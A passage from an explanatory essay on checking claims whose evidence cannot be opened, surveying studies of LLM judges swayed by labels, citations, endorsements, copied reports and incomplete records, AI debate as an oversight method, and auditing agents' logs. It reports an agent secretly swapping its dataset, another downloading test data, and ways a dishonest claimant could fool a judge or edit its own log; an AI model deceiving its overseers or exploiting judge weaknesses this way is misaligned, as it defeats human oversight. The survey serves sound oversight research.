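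Other data become hard to retrieve. *Impact of contacting study authors to obtain additional data for systematic reviews* (2014) mentions data stored on a floppy disk. In the brain-imaging study, authors were less likely to answer if they did not know the person asking, or if the request went to the email address printed in the paper. Neither factor has much to do with whether the results are true. *EthoCRED* (2024), a framework for judging studies of how pollutants affect animal behaviour, accordingly does not treat a study as unreliable just because its raw data are missing.

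A refusal to share data may still be informative. In *Willingness to Share Research Data Is Related to the Strength of the Evidence and the Quality of Reporting of Statistical Results* (2011), Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar compared 49 psychology papers by whether their authors had shared data on request. Papers whose authors had not shared had weaker evidence and more apparent statistical errors. Careless record-keeping could explain both the errors and the reluctance to share, without any dishonesty.

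Some claimants also lose more than others by refusing. A busy doctor loses nothing by ignoring a stranger's email, but an author who ignores Miyakawa's request loses a publication in his journal. Surgisphere stood to lose two papers and its reputation, and it still did not satisfy the reviewers its own co-authors had chosen.

### Letting a third party look

Surgisphere objected to transferring its data to the reviewers' servers. A claimant with a real duty of confidentiality can avoid such a transfer by letting approved outsiders work on the data where they are held, as the UK Biobank does.

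Pérignon, Gadouche and colleagues (2019) describe a working system of this kind in *Certify reproducibility with confidential data*. It involves two French bodies. CASD is a secure data centre through which approved researchers analyse confidential records, including those of the national statistics office and several ministries. Cascad is an agency that certifies whether a paper's code and data produce its results. The procedure runs as follows:

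1. The researcher analyses the records inside CASD's secure environment, and cannot download them.
2. Once the paper is ready, the researcher sends it to cascad with the code and requests a certificate.
3. A cascad reviewer with permission to use the data receives a copy of the researcher's virtual workspace, with the same source data and software.
4. The reviewer runs the code and compares the output with the tables and figures in the paper.
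5. Cascad writes a report, grades how closely the results match and issues a certificate, which the researcher can attach when submitting the paper to a journal.

The journal's editors never see the confidential records, so they have to trust cascad. But cascad gains nothing from the paper's conclusions and risks its reputation if it certifies carelessly. Several of the article's authors helped to found or run the two bodies, so their account is not an independent evaluation.

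A certificate shows that the data and code existed when the reviewer used them, and that together they produced the published numbers. This would expose an author who had typed in a better result or reported an analysis that the code does not perform. Like any reproduction, it does not show whether the finding would hold with new data. It also does not show that the author reported every analysis or that the records are true. In the French system, the reason to trust the records is that a government office collected the data and the researcher has no opportunity to alter the originals.

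Surgisphere held its own data, so a certificate of this kind would have been much weaker evidence. Its reviewers had planned three tasks, and cascad's procedure covers only the last, repeating the analysis. A spreadsheet of invented patients would pass that test if it produced the published tables. To catch the fraud, a third party would also have to trace the records to their origin, for example by reading the contracts and asking a few of the hospitals whether they had supplied these patients. Watson and the other signatories asked for something similar when they called for totals for each hospital and access to the data-sharing agreements. The MIT paper would have needed a similar check, with someone contacting the company directly and in confidence.

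The data and code policy of the American Economic Association, which publishes several leading economics journals, requires authors to make third-party checks possible even when their data are confidential. Authors need not publish such data, but they cannot be the only people with access to them. They must explain where the data came from and how another researcher could apply for them, including any cost or delay. They must normally still publish their code. They must also keep the restricted data for at least five years after publication and give reasonable help to anyone who tries to repeat the work.

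Before publication, the association's data editor checks the materials. If the authors are allowed to share the data privately, his team can run the code itself and then leave the data out of the public archive. Otherwise, he can ask someone who already has lawful access, such as another approved researcher or a certifier like cascad, to run the code and report back. If nobody is available, his team can read the code and documentation but cannot confirm that the code produces the published numbers.

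Requiring non-exclusive access makes a later check possible even when an early one fails. On its face, the requirement would exclude a dataset that a company will show to only one researcher. It would also exclude some honest work, because companies sometimes grant access on those terms.

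## Do AI judges discount sources they cannot open?

A certifier can run the code behind a paper, but a language model acting as a judge often has only a page of text. A developer gives it a question, one or two answers and some instructions, and it returns a verdict with a short reason. Unless it can search or open files, all it has of a cited source is a few names, a title and a year, and all it has of an author's qualifications is a phrase such as "written by an expert". If the agent with the 31 repairs submitted its report to such a judge, the judge would have only the agent's own account of the paywalled paper and the internal log.

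An ideal judge would give little weight to words that any claimant can type, such as "see the internal log". It would give more weight to a label that the system's operator has checked, such as "written by a professor", especially when it cannot assess the answer itself. That label adds little if the judge can follow a proof line by line, but it may be the best evidence available if the judge knows nothing about the subject. An ideal judge would also mention the label in its reasons whenever the label changed its verdict.

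### Identical answers with different labels

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) measured the effect of source labels by changing the labels and keeping the text the same. They took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a test of creative writing. Below each pair they added a line about each author, for example that a human expert wrote the first answer and an unknown source generated the second. Then they swapped the labels and asked again. A judge that considered only the text would make the same choices both times.

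GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 62% of pairs when that explanation was labeled "expert" and the other "unknown". With the labels swapped, it chose the first explanation in 44%, a shift of 18 points. The shift was 7 points for "human" and "unknown", and 4 points for "human" and "language model". Labels mattered more for stories, where swapping "human" and "language model" shifted GPT-4o's choices by 16 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 22. Overall, the judges preferred text labeled as written by experts, then humans, then language models, then unknown authors. In their written reasons, they cited qualities such as clarity or completeness and never mentioned a label.

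The evidence for this exact order is thin in places. The researchers tried the expert label only with GPT-4o on ELI5, and only against "unknown", so they inferred that "expert" ranks above "human" because the expert label produced a larger shift. Some of the smaller shifts amount to four pairs in 100, which could be chance.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) is a larger follow-up that used the same datasets with six judges and more kinds of label. It gives the same 18-point figure for the expert label, again for GPT-4o on ELI5, so it adds no separate support for that result. But it shows that other labels affect a wider range of judges. The table gives the shifts for the short stories, in percentage points.

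| Judge | Human over language model | Written in 2025 over 1950 | Educated over uneducated author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 9 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 31 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 29 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 71 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 14 | 46 |

Some of these preferences make sense in other settings, since a scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date. A shift of 71 points between two stories that the judge could read in full is harder to justify. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current judges may behave differently.

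In both datasets, the judges mentioned whether an author was a human or a model in at most 2% of their reasons. Even when a judge mentioned a label, the mention did not reliably predict the label's effect. On ELI5, Qwen3 referred to the date in 57% of its reasons, and its choices still shifted by 32 points. It referred to the author's ethnicity in 46%, yet its choices hardly changed. Someone auditing the judge by reading its reasons would therefore miss some labels that influenced it and suspect others that had little effect.

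An earlier judge's score can have a similar influence. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave eight judges random scores presented as genuine previous evaluations. Seven of the eight marked the work lower than they did without the scores. The effects ranged from negligible to fairly large (0.09 to 0.71 standard deviations). In one test with GPT-4.1, a warning appeared to restore accuracy to its level without the scores, but the uncertainty was about 5 points either way. The paper recommends leaving such information out of the prompt where possible.

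### Citations and endorsements

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) reports that citations have a more complicated effect than simply making models too willing to accept false claims. The study combined true and false claims with real and invented citations in general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Seven models responded to these prompts, and another model marked each response as correct or hallucinated. The seven models were not grading someone else's work, but like a text-only judge they could not open the sources.

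The largest effect was on true claims. Adding an invented citation raised the error rate on these claims in all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points. For GPT-5.4 mini it rose from 18% to 37%, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 32% to 47%. Real citations also raised the error rate in six of the models, by 3 to 16 points.

On false claims, invented citations reduced errors by about 7 to 14 points in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. They increased errors by up to 5 points in two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, and had almost no effect on DeepSeek V3.2. With these citations, Llama, Claude and GPT did worse on true claims and better on false ones, as they would if a citation made them more inclined to reject any claim. That looks more like suspicion than deference. Other explanations are possible because the grader's single yes-or-no label does not separate responses that denied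 a true claim from those that went wrong in another way, such as by inventing details about the source.

Attributing an invented paper to a leading journal rather than an obscure one made no consistent difference. The position of the citation mattered more, and sentences that opened with "According to" and the source were usually among the most harmful. Because the direction of the effect depends on the model, a developer cannot correct for citations by applying the same discount to every model.

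The effect of endorsements is easier to interpret. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 open models on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. A line added below each question said that someone endorsed one of the answers, without giving a reason. The endorser had one of four ranks, which in medicine ran from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. On one set of medical exam questions, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% correctly without an endorsement. The table shows how endorsements changed its accuracy, in percentage points.

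| Endorser | Endorses the right answer | Endorses a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −13 | −2 |
| Third-year medical student | −5 | −3 |
| Chief medical resident | +12 | −9 |
| Board-certified physician | +38 | −36 |

When a physician endorsed an answer, the model's accuracy rose to 92% if that answer was right and fell to 19% if it was wrong. A student's endorsement of the right answer made the model less accurate, so the model was not simply copying whatever answer it saw.

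Mammen and colleagues call this authority bias, but some of this deference is reasonable. Physicians know more medicine than first-year students, and a model that scores 54% on its own would often do better by following a real physician. But the model can judge the endorser only by the stated title, and someone making a false claim can type "board-certified physician" as easily as "first-year student".

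The experiment has other limits. No model had more than 32 billion parameters. The researchers read each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters, so models built to reason at length could not do so before answering. Some results are also hard to explain by the endorser's authority. Qwen 2.5 14B's score on the mathematics questions rose from 30% to as much as 48% when someone endorsed a *wrong* answer, which suggests that any extra line could disturb the results.

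The researchers also weakened the effect by changing the models' internal activity. They averaged the difference in activity between text in an expert's style and text in a beginner's, then subtracted that average while the model answered. This moved accuracy back towards the level it had without an endorsement, but the method requires access to the model's internals.

### Three copies of one report

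A claimant can also make a weak source look stronger by repeating it. If one news report raises a judge's belief in a claim from 0.5 to 0.75, three independent reports of the same strength would raise it to 0.96, but three reprints of one report should leave it at 0.75.

Such copies are common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 English news articles and linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. They then tested whether four AI judges count copies as separate confirmations. The claims were about invented people, so the judges could not know from training which ones the researchers had designated as true and which as lies. The table gives the share of 80 lies that each judge accepted.

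| Judge | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| phi4 14B | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With no report, the judges accepted almost none of these lies. Three copies of a report persuaded Llama and phi4 far more often than one report did, and a note about the shared source made no significant difference. Much of the copies' effect depended on the outlet names. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama accepted none of the lies and phi4 accepted 62%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted nearly every lie after one report, so its acceptance rate had little room to rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 0.64 to 0.76 could be chance.

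The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as lies, so their verdicts gave almost no evidence of which claims were true.

Gemini 2.5 Pro responded most to the note, but it overcorrected. Three reprints are worth as much as one report, so an ideal judge would have accepted these claims about as often as after one report. Gemini Pro rejected all of them, including the true ones. It did much the same when the researchers replaced the note with a table showing that the reports came from one wire story.

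These figures come from a test in which the judges had to answer true or false. When Metales and colleagues also let them answer "unsure", Gemini Pro accepted only 11% of the lies after one report and chose "unsure" for the rest. Its acceptance rose to 59% after three copies of the report and to 100% after three differently worded reports. Phi4 went from 33% after one report to 96% after three copies. The "unsure" option made Gemini Pro, but not phi4, more cautious about a single report, and both judges still treated repetition as confirmation.

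Removing copies before the judge sees them helps the weaker judges more than telling them about the copies. The researchers inserted claims into real news articles and used software to show the judge only one article from each group of copies. Phi4's acceptance of copied lies fell from 57% to 9%, while its acceptance of truths fell by 2.4 percentage points. Part of the drop for lies comes from the test's design, because the researchers had used the same software to select the copied articles.

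The software compared wording, so it missed copies that a language model had reworded. To catch these, the researchers added a test of whether a report contained new names and figures. With that test, phi4's acceptance of reworded lies fell from 67% to 14%. Llama's fell similarly, but its acceptance of truths also fell by 10 points, because it had relied on repetition to accept them. The method did not help when two sources coordinated a lie without copying each other.

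### Records with missing entries

An accurate but incomplete source can also mislead a judge. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with RFCs, the numbered documents in which the internet's technical standards are published. A public index lists which RFCs have replaced others. The researchers wrote answers that cited a replaced RFC as current and asked four judges to find any fault. The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both the old and the new RFC, but not the sentences in the abstracts that announced the replacement.

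When the researchers added a line from a correct record of replacements, every judge caught at least 47 of the 48 faulty answers. A simple program could have done the same by looking up each document in the record. The researchers then randomly removed half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 faults each judge caught.

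| Judge | No record | Record lists the document as "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, even though they still had both documents. They made no criticism of most of the faulty answers they missed. Changing the wording to "no replacement recorded" barely helped, although that statement was true. The judges made the same mistake as a reader who decides a paper does not exist because it is missing from one index. The researchers repeated the test with another random half of the replacements missing, and every judge again caught fewer faults.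 The two halves overlapped, so the result is based on 36 replacements.

Warnings helped three of the judges but also led to wrong objections. The test included older RFCs that newer ones had updated but not replaced, so citing them was still correct. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to none of 48 such citations when it had the incomplete record without a warning, but to 8 when it was warned, the same number as when it had no record. Shah and colleagues infer that the warned judges went back to relying on the documents instead of weighing them against the record.

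In a later exploratory run, the judges had the option to report that the record conflicted with the other evidence. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faults, which suggests it had often detected the problem but had no suitable way to report it. The other judges did so for at most three.

The judges reasonably trusted a record when nothing suggested it was incomplete, and a correct record had also reduced their false alarms. A developer who tests a judge only with complete records will not find out how it behaves when entries are missing. RFCs may also be an easy case, since a new one often repeats much of the old abstract. An amended contract may look quite different from the original, which would make the judge more dependent on the record.

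### Signals that judges ignore

Judges sometimes ignore a source that they have been told to follow. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested judges with an answer key in which the correct answer had been swapped for a different one. The judges often failed to follow the new key when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. When the swapped answer matched what they already believed, they graded almost as accurately as with the original key, so the failures came from that conflict rather than from an inability to follow a key.

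Metales and colleagues found similar resistance to claims that contradicted well-known facts. After three copies, phi4 and the two Gemini judges accepted between 16% and 31% of such lies, compared with 76% to 100% of lies about invented people. Because of the same resistance, they accepted only 11% to 39% of legitimate updates to well-known facts after three copies.

Some false signals had no effect or made judges more sceptical. A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise any judge's acceptance of lies. Attributing three identical reports to Reuters, AP and BBC News lowered acceptance from 90% to 55% for phi4 and from 76% to 50% for Gemini Pro. Word-for-word agreement between rival news organizations may have looked suspicious. In the tests by Marioriyad and colleagues, labels for an author's gender or ethnicity moved verdicts by no more than 8 points, with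 no consistent pattern.

A judge's own knowledge can protect it from a false signal only if it knows something about the claim. A model can't have learned in training how many bugs an agent fixed in private trials. So unless it also receives the log, a judge asked to accept "31 of 40" is in much the same position as the judges that read about invented people.

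## Can debate help a judge who cannot see the evidence?

A judge with only the agent's account of its 31 repairs might do better if a second AI system argued the other side. This oversight method, called debate, has AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, who may be a person or a less capable model. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping it would help people oversee AI systems whose work they could not assess unaided. A judge who would not have found the flaw in an argument may still recognize it once an opponent points it out.

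Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can sometimes question it. The judge is then in much the same position as an ordinary verifier who hears only from the claimant. In some experiments, researchers assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time, so the judge cannot assume it is honest.

### Why a dispute must end in something checkable

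Suppose the agent claims 31 repairs in 40 trials, and an opponent who has read the log knows that the true number is 28. The judge has time to check only one trial. The opponent asks the agent to split its total, and the agent answers that 16 repairs came from the first 20 trials and 15 from the last 20. Since the total is false, at least one of these two numbers must be false. The opponent disputes that number, and the agent splits it again. After at most six splits, they disagree about a single trial, and the judge checks it to decide the debate. An honest agent is safe because any number the opponent ends up disputing is true.

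In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) describe the 2018 debate protocol as one in which the judge validates the entire debate by assessing only one component of the argument.

The procedure fails if the judge cannot check the last trial. The agent says the log shows bug 17 as fixed, the opponent says it does not, and the judge cannot open the log. Neither debater is penalized for lying, so the judge cannot tell which one to believe, even though the dispute has narrowed from 40 trials to one. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is right.

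Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a variant called prover-estimator debate in 2025. Part of its guarantee depends on claims having several independent pieces of supporting evidence. According to a forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, the judge cannot confirm that independence within the protocol.

### Debates about a hidden story

Khan and colleagues tested debate on judges who could not see the evidence, using questions about science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge who had not read it then chose between them. For comparison, the researchers also tested consultancy, in which a single copy argued for one of the answers. They limited both kinds of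 transcript to 900 words so that any advantage of debate would not come merely from giving the judge more to read.

| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% | Not tested |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Debate closed well over half of the gap between the AI judge's accuracy with and without the story, while consultancy barely helped. The researchers also made the debaters and consultants more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the judge more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy.

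These models are now old, so the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the experiment still shows what the judges relied on. Debaters could put a quote from the story between special tags. A program then checked whether the quote matched the story exactly, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked it as verified or unverified. Judges were told to trust only verified quotes, but the AI judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

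When the researchers removed the quotes and left only the arguments, the AI judge became less accurate in both debate and consultancy. It did best with quotes alone. Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes.

### What a verified quote leaves out

A verified mark shows that the quoted words appear in the story in that order, but not that the passage supports the debater's answer. If a story contained the sentence "Nobody believed that Harris had stolen the map", a debater could quote "Harris had stolen the map" and receive a verified mark. Because the program ignored punctuation, a debater could also turn a character's question into a statement. The mark also does not show who is speaking or whether that character is lying.

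A debater can also mislead with quotes that are accurate and fair on their own, by leaving out the passages that contradict them. Khan and colleagues studied all 161 wrong verdicts among the 953 that their human judges gave in the final test. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Judges often asked for contrary passages and received none, but they could not tell whether a dishonest consultant was withholding them or an honest one had none to give.

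Debate reduces this problem because the opponent has read the same story and can quote the missing passage, provided it finds it. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotes badly, often overlooking a line that would have settled the question. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes. (A verdict could have more than one cause.) Human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters.

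The judges' confidence was more useful. Keeping only the debate verdicts in which a human judge was at least 75% confident left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. A verifier could therefore accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone who can open the source.

The result depends on both debaters and the quote-checking program having access to the story. If the evidence is a private log that only the claimant holds, an opponent cannot quote from it and the program cannot check the claimant's quotes. Surgisphere's critics lacked access to its data and had to argue from public statistics. Even with access, searching a whole scientific literature for the decisive passage would be much harder than searching one short story. Khan and colleagues point out that their models had training that tends to make them honest, so a deliberately deceptive debater might be better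 at arguing for a false answer.

### A rationed fact-checker

A judge that cannot read a document might still be able to ask a few questions of someone who can. An experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 tested whether this helps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional worlds, covering their politics, history and unresolved problems. The experiment used 106 questions about these worlds, each of which required several facts from the description and had one correct answer and one plausible wrong one.

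Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could both read the description, debated each question. The judge saw only the transcript, but it could submit a limited number of statements from the debate to a fact-checker. This was another copy of the same model, which had the description and was supposed to answer "yes" if the text supported the statement, "no" if it contradicted it, and "not addressed" otherwise. The debaters argued each question three times, for a total of 318 debates for each combination of judge and query limit. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

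| Queries allowed | Larger judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | Smaller judge (Llama 3 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% (39 debates) | Not tested |

Allowing one fact-checking query made the larger judge worse. It was fooled in 28 of 318 debates, compared with 6 when it had no queries. It read the same transcripts both times, so harder debates do not explain the increase. The smaller judge was also fooled more often with queries, though its increase after a single query could be chance. The perfect score with twenty queries does not show that twenty are better than none, because it comes from only 39 debates, and a judge with a true failure rate of 7% would still have a reasonable chance of getting them all right.

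The author read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without queries and wrongly with them, and found two main causes.

- **The fact-checker rejected a true statement.** In one debate the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron without dispute. The text said that the government paid and did not mention a dispute. The fact-checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", which made the honest debater look like a liar. Mistakes of this kind explained about 60% of the larger judge's new errors.
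- **The fact-checker confirmed something irrelevant.** The judge asked about a true but unimportant statement by the dishonest debater, received a "yes", and concluded that this debater had the better case. This explained about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors.

A better fact-checker would prevent many of the false rejections, so they are partly due to a flaw in the experiment. Irrelevant confirmations are harder to prevent, because the fact-checker answered correctly and the judge drew the wrong conclusion. A dishonest claimant could exploit this by surrounding one false statement with many true ones, since a judge with two queries would probably use both on true statements.

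The larger judge's success with no queries is surprising, because it knew nothing about the fictional worlds and could not check any facts. One possible explanation is that the dishonest debater did not invent much. The sample round in the post is about whether a blockade strengthened one country's economy. The honest debater says that the country's iron output overtook its earlier bronze output and that its rival lost 60% of its toll revenue. The dishonest debater does not deny either fact and argues only that they matter less than they seem. A judge can weigh that argument without the text. If the dishonest debater had denied the figures and made up others, the judge would have had much less to go on. The author leaves open whether a cleverer strategy would win more often.

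These results all come from one unreviewed forum post that used small models, so the percentages may not apply to current judges. They do show that access to a reliable source can hurt a judge who asks about the wrong things or reads too much into the answers.

### Judges who test a critic's point

A judge may also have all the relevant material but lack the skill to check it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied such judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). A stronger model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a weaker one decided whether it was correct. In consultancy, the stronger model also defended its solution. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. No model had to defend an answer it had not chosen, which makes consultancy a fairer comparison than in the experiments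 with stories.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1. For each type of solution, correct and incorrect, they calculated

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and then averaged the two results. For incorrect solutions, precision is the share of rejections that were justified, and recall is the share of bad solutions caught. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because it never catches a bad one.

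The table shows the percentage-point change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate. The last two columns show how often a judge that reached a correct verdict had done some checking of its own.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
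| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. Where it helped, it mainly led judges to approve fewer incorrect solutions. The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pairing came partly from a prompt that made the judge do badly in consultancy. With a simpler prompt the gain was 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider more reliable.

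Judges that gained from debate treated the critic's objection as a claim to test. Those that did not gain often stopped checking once a critic was present and summarized what it said as if it were testimony. Single judges defer to labels such as "expert" in a similar way, but the judges in these debates had the means to check.

However, testing the objection may not have caused the gains in the table. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so even an attentive judge had little to learn from it. Five pairings are too few to separate these explanations. In addition, another AI model produced the checking rates by reviewing the transcripts, and no human has confirmed its labels.

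### Three nodes and a sum of three

One programming problem from the study shows how a good objection works. It involves trees, which are diagrams of points, called nodes, that branch out from a single root. A node's subtree size is the number of nodes in the branch that starts there, including the node itself. Given n nodes and a target s, the program must build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to s, or answer "No" if none exists.

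The smallest possible sum comes from a star, in which every other node hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree has size n and each of the other n − 1 nodes has size 1, so the total is

n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1

The largest sum comes from a chain, where the sizes run n, n − 1 and so on down to 1. With three nodes, the star gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 and the chain gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. No other shape is possible, so the program should answer "No" to any target except 5 or 6.

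The proposed program rejected only targets below n or above the chain's total. Given n = 3 and s = 3, it therefore answered "Yes" but built a star with a sum of 5.

Without a critic, the judge checked the program on the problem statement's examples and a trivial two-node case. The program passed them all, so the judge approved it. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the true minimum was 2n − 1. The judge derived this minimum for itself, traced the program on a small target below it, and rejected the program. The researchers' two accounts differ over who supplied the failing case. In the paper, the judge came up with a test that neither debater had run, but in the forum summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the critic gave a concrete example. In both accounts, the case had only three nodes, so the judge could check it by hand instead of trusting the critic.

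The gpt-oss judge had a similar opportunity and missed it. The critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was 0, printing 4 instead of 1. The judge wrote a table stating that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, but the program had no such rule. The judge then approved the program with 99% confidence.

Critics also objected to a correct solution in 3% to 11% of the programming debates, often after tracing the code wrongly, but in less than 2% of the logic debates. A false trace can look convincing to a judge that does not run the program. In one case, the judge invented a bug and rejected a correct program that both debaters had endorsed. Running the code would have exposed such errors.

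### How much argument does a judge need?

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Where debate helped, judges who saw only that statement gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. One independent critique may therefore be enough for judging a finished piece of work, and it takes less effort than a full debate.

Longer debates may matter more when developers use the judge's verdicts to train the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an extra rebuttal helped more when the judge was weaker. With that rebuttal, a weakened judge was nearly as accurate as a standard judge without it.

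Debate also helps a stronger judge less. When Elasky and colleagues kept the original prompt but replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The new judge did much better in consultancy because it could find more of the errors by itself, and it did no worse in debate.

A more skilled judge still could not check a log that it cannot open. A critic can help the judge assess the agent's report by raising objections that the judge can check without the log. For example, it might notice that the report gives 31 out of 40 as 80%, when it is 77.5%, or that the public collection of bugs the agent says it used contains only 36. But if the critic says that the log shows 27 repairs, even a judge that wants to check this number cannot do so without the log.

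## What can a record of a run prove?

If the agent handed over the log of its 40 trials, a judge could count the repairs instead of weighing arguments about them. Two experiments found that such records help an auditor a great deal, but both used accurate records. A claimant who controls its own log can edit it, so a verifier also needs assurance that the log is the original.

### How much logs and code help an auditor

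Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, built a test from projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. For each of four methodological faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. An AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each project had the fault, using either the paper alone or the paper, logs and code. The last column gives the likelihood ratio, calculated from their results, of an accusation made with the full record.

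| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Likelihood ratio of an accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable or easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 2.1 |
| Letting test data leak into training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 3.8 |
| Reporting a misleading measure | 49.0% | 73.5% | 2.6 |
| Trying several versions and reporting the one with the best test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 2.5 |
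| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 2.6 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the auditor learned almost nothing from the paper alone. In one Agent Laboratory project, for example, the system invented its own dataset instead of using the one provided, and recorded in its log that it did so for faster training or prototyping. The paper did not mention the switch, so reading it more carefully would not have revealed it.

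Even with the full record, the auditor flagged 30% of the sound projects as faulty. If one project in ten had a given fault, more than three-quarters of its flags would be false. The auditor also had an easier task than a real reviewer, because its instructions named the fault and explained how to recognize it. Since it received the logs and code together, the results do not show how much each contributed.

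How a claimant organizes its records also matters. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe a research system that saves every query, report and version of its code, and links them so that an auditor can trace a claim to the analysis behind it. They took 50 claims from one of its projects, on classifying stars whose brightness varies, and altered 25 to make the results look better. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the altered claims, and repeated the test with five different selections.

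The auditor's F1 score was 0.965 with the linked records and 0.268 with only the report. An auditor that flagged every claim would have scored 0.67, so a score of 0.268 means the auditor missed most of the alterations.

The same model did less well with records from two other research systems, where the evidence was present but scattered. One altered claim gave the share of stars with data in a particular colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught it, because the summary of the dataset referred to another file for the true figure. In another case, Queen and colleagues removed a warning that the same data had been used both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed this, because the evidence was spread across separate experiments.

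Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors planted in a paper. Everyone had the paper and the code, but four people also had the linked records and an AI assistant to search them. Those four found an average of 3.5 errors each, and the others found 0.25. The researchers were testing their own system, and with so few people, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The benefit may also have come as much from the assistant as from the records.

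Records can help people repair work as well as criticize it. In another project, an auditor discovered that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data and could identify the round of research in which this happened. The team went back to the version saved before that round, tightened the restrictions on the system and continued from there.

### Why a log needs an outside witness

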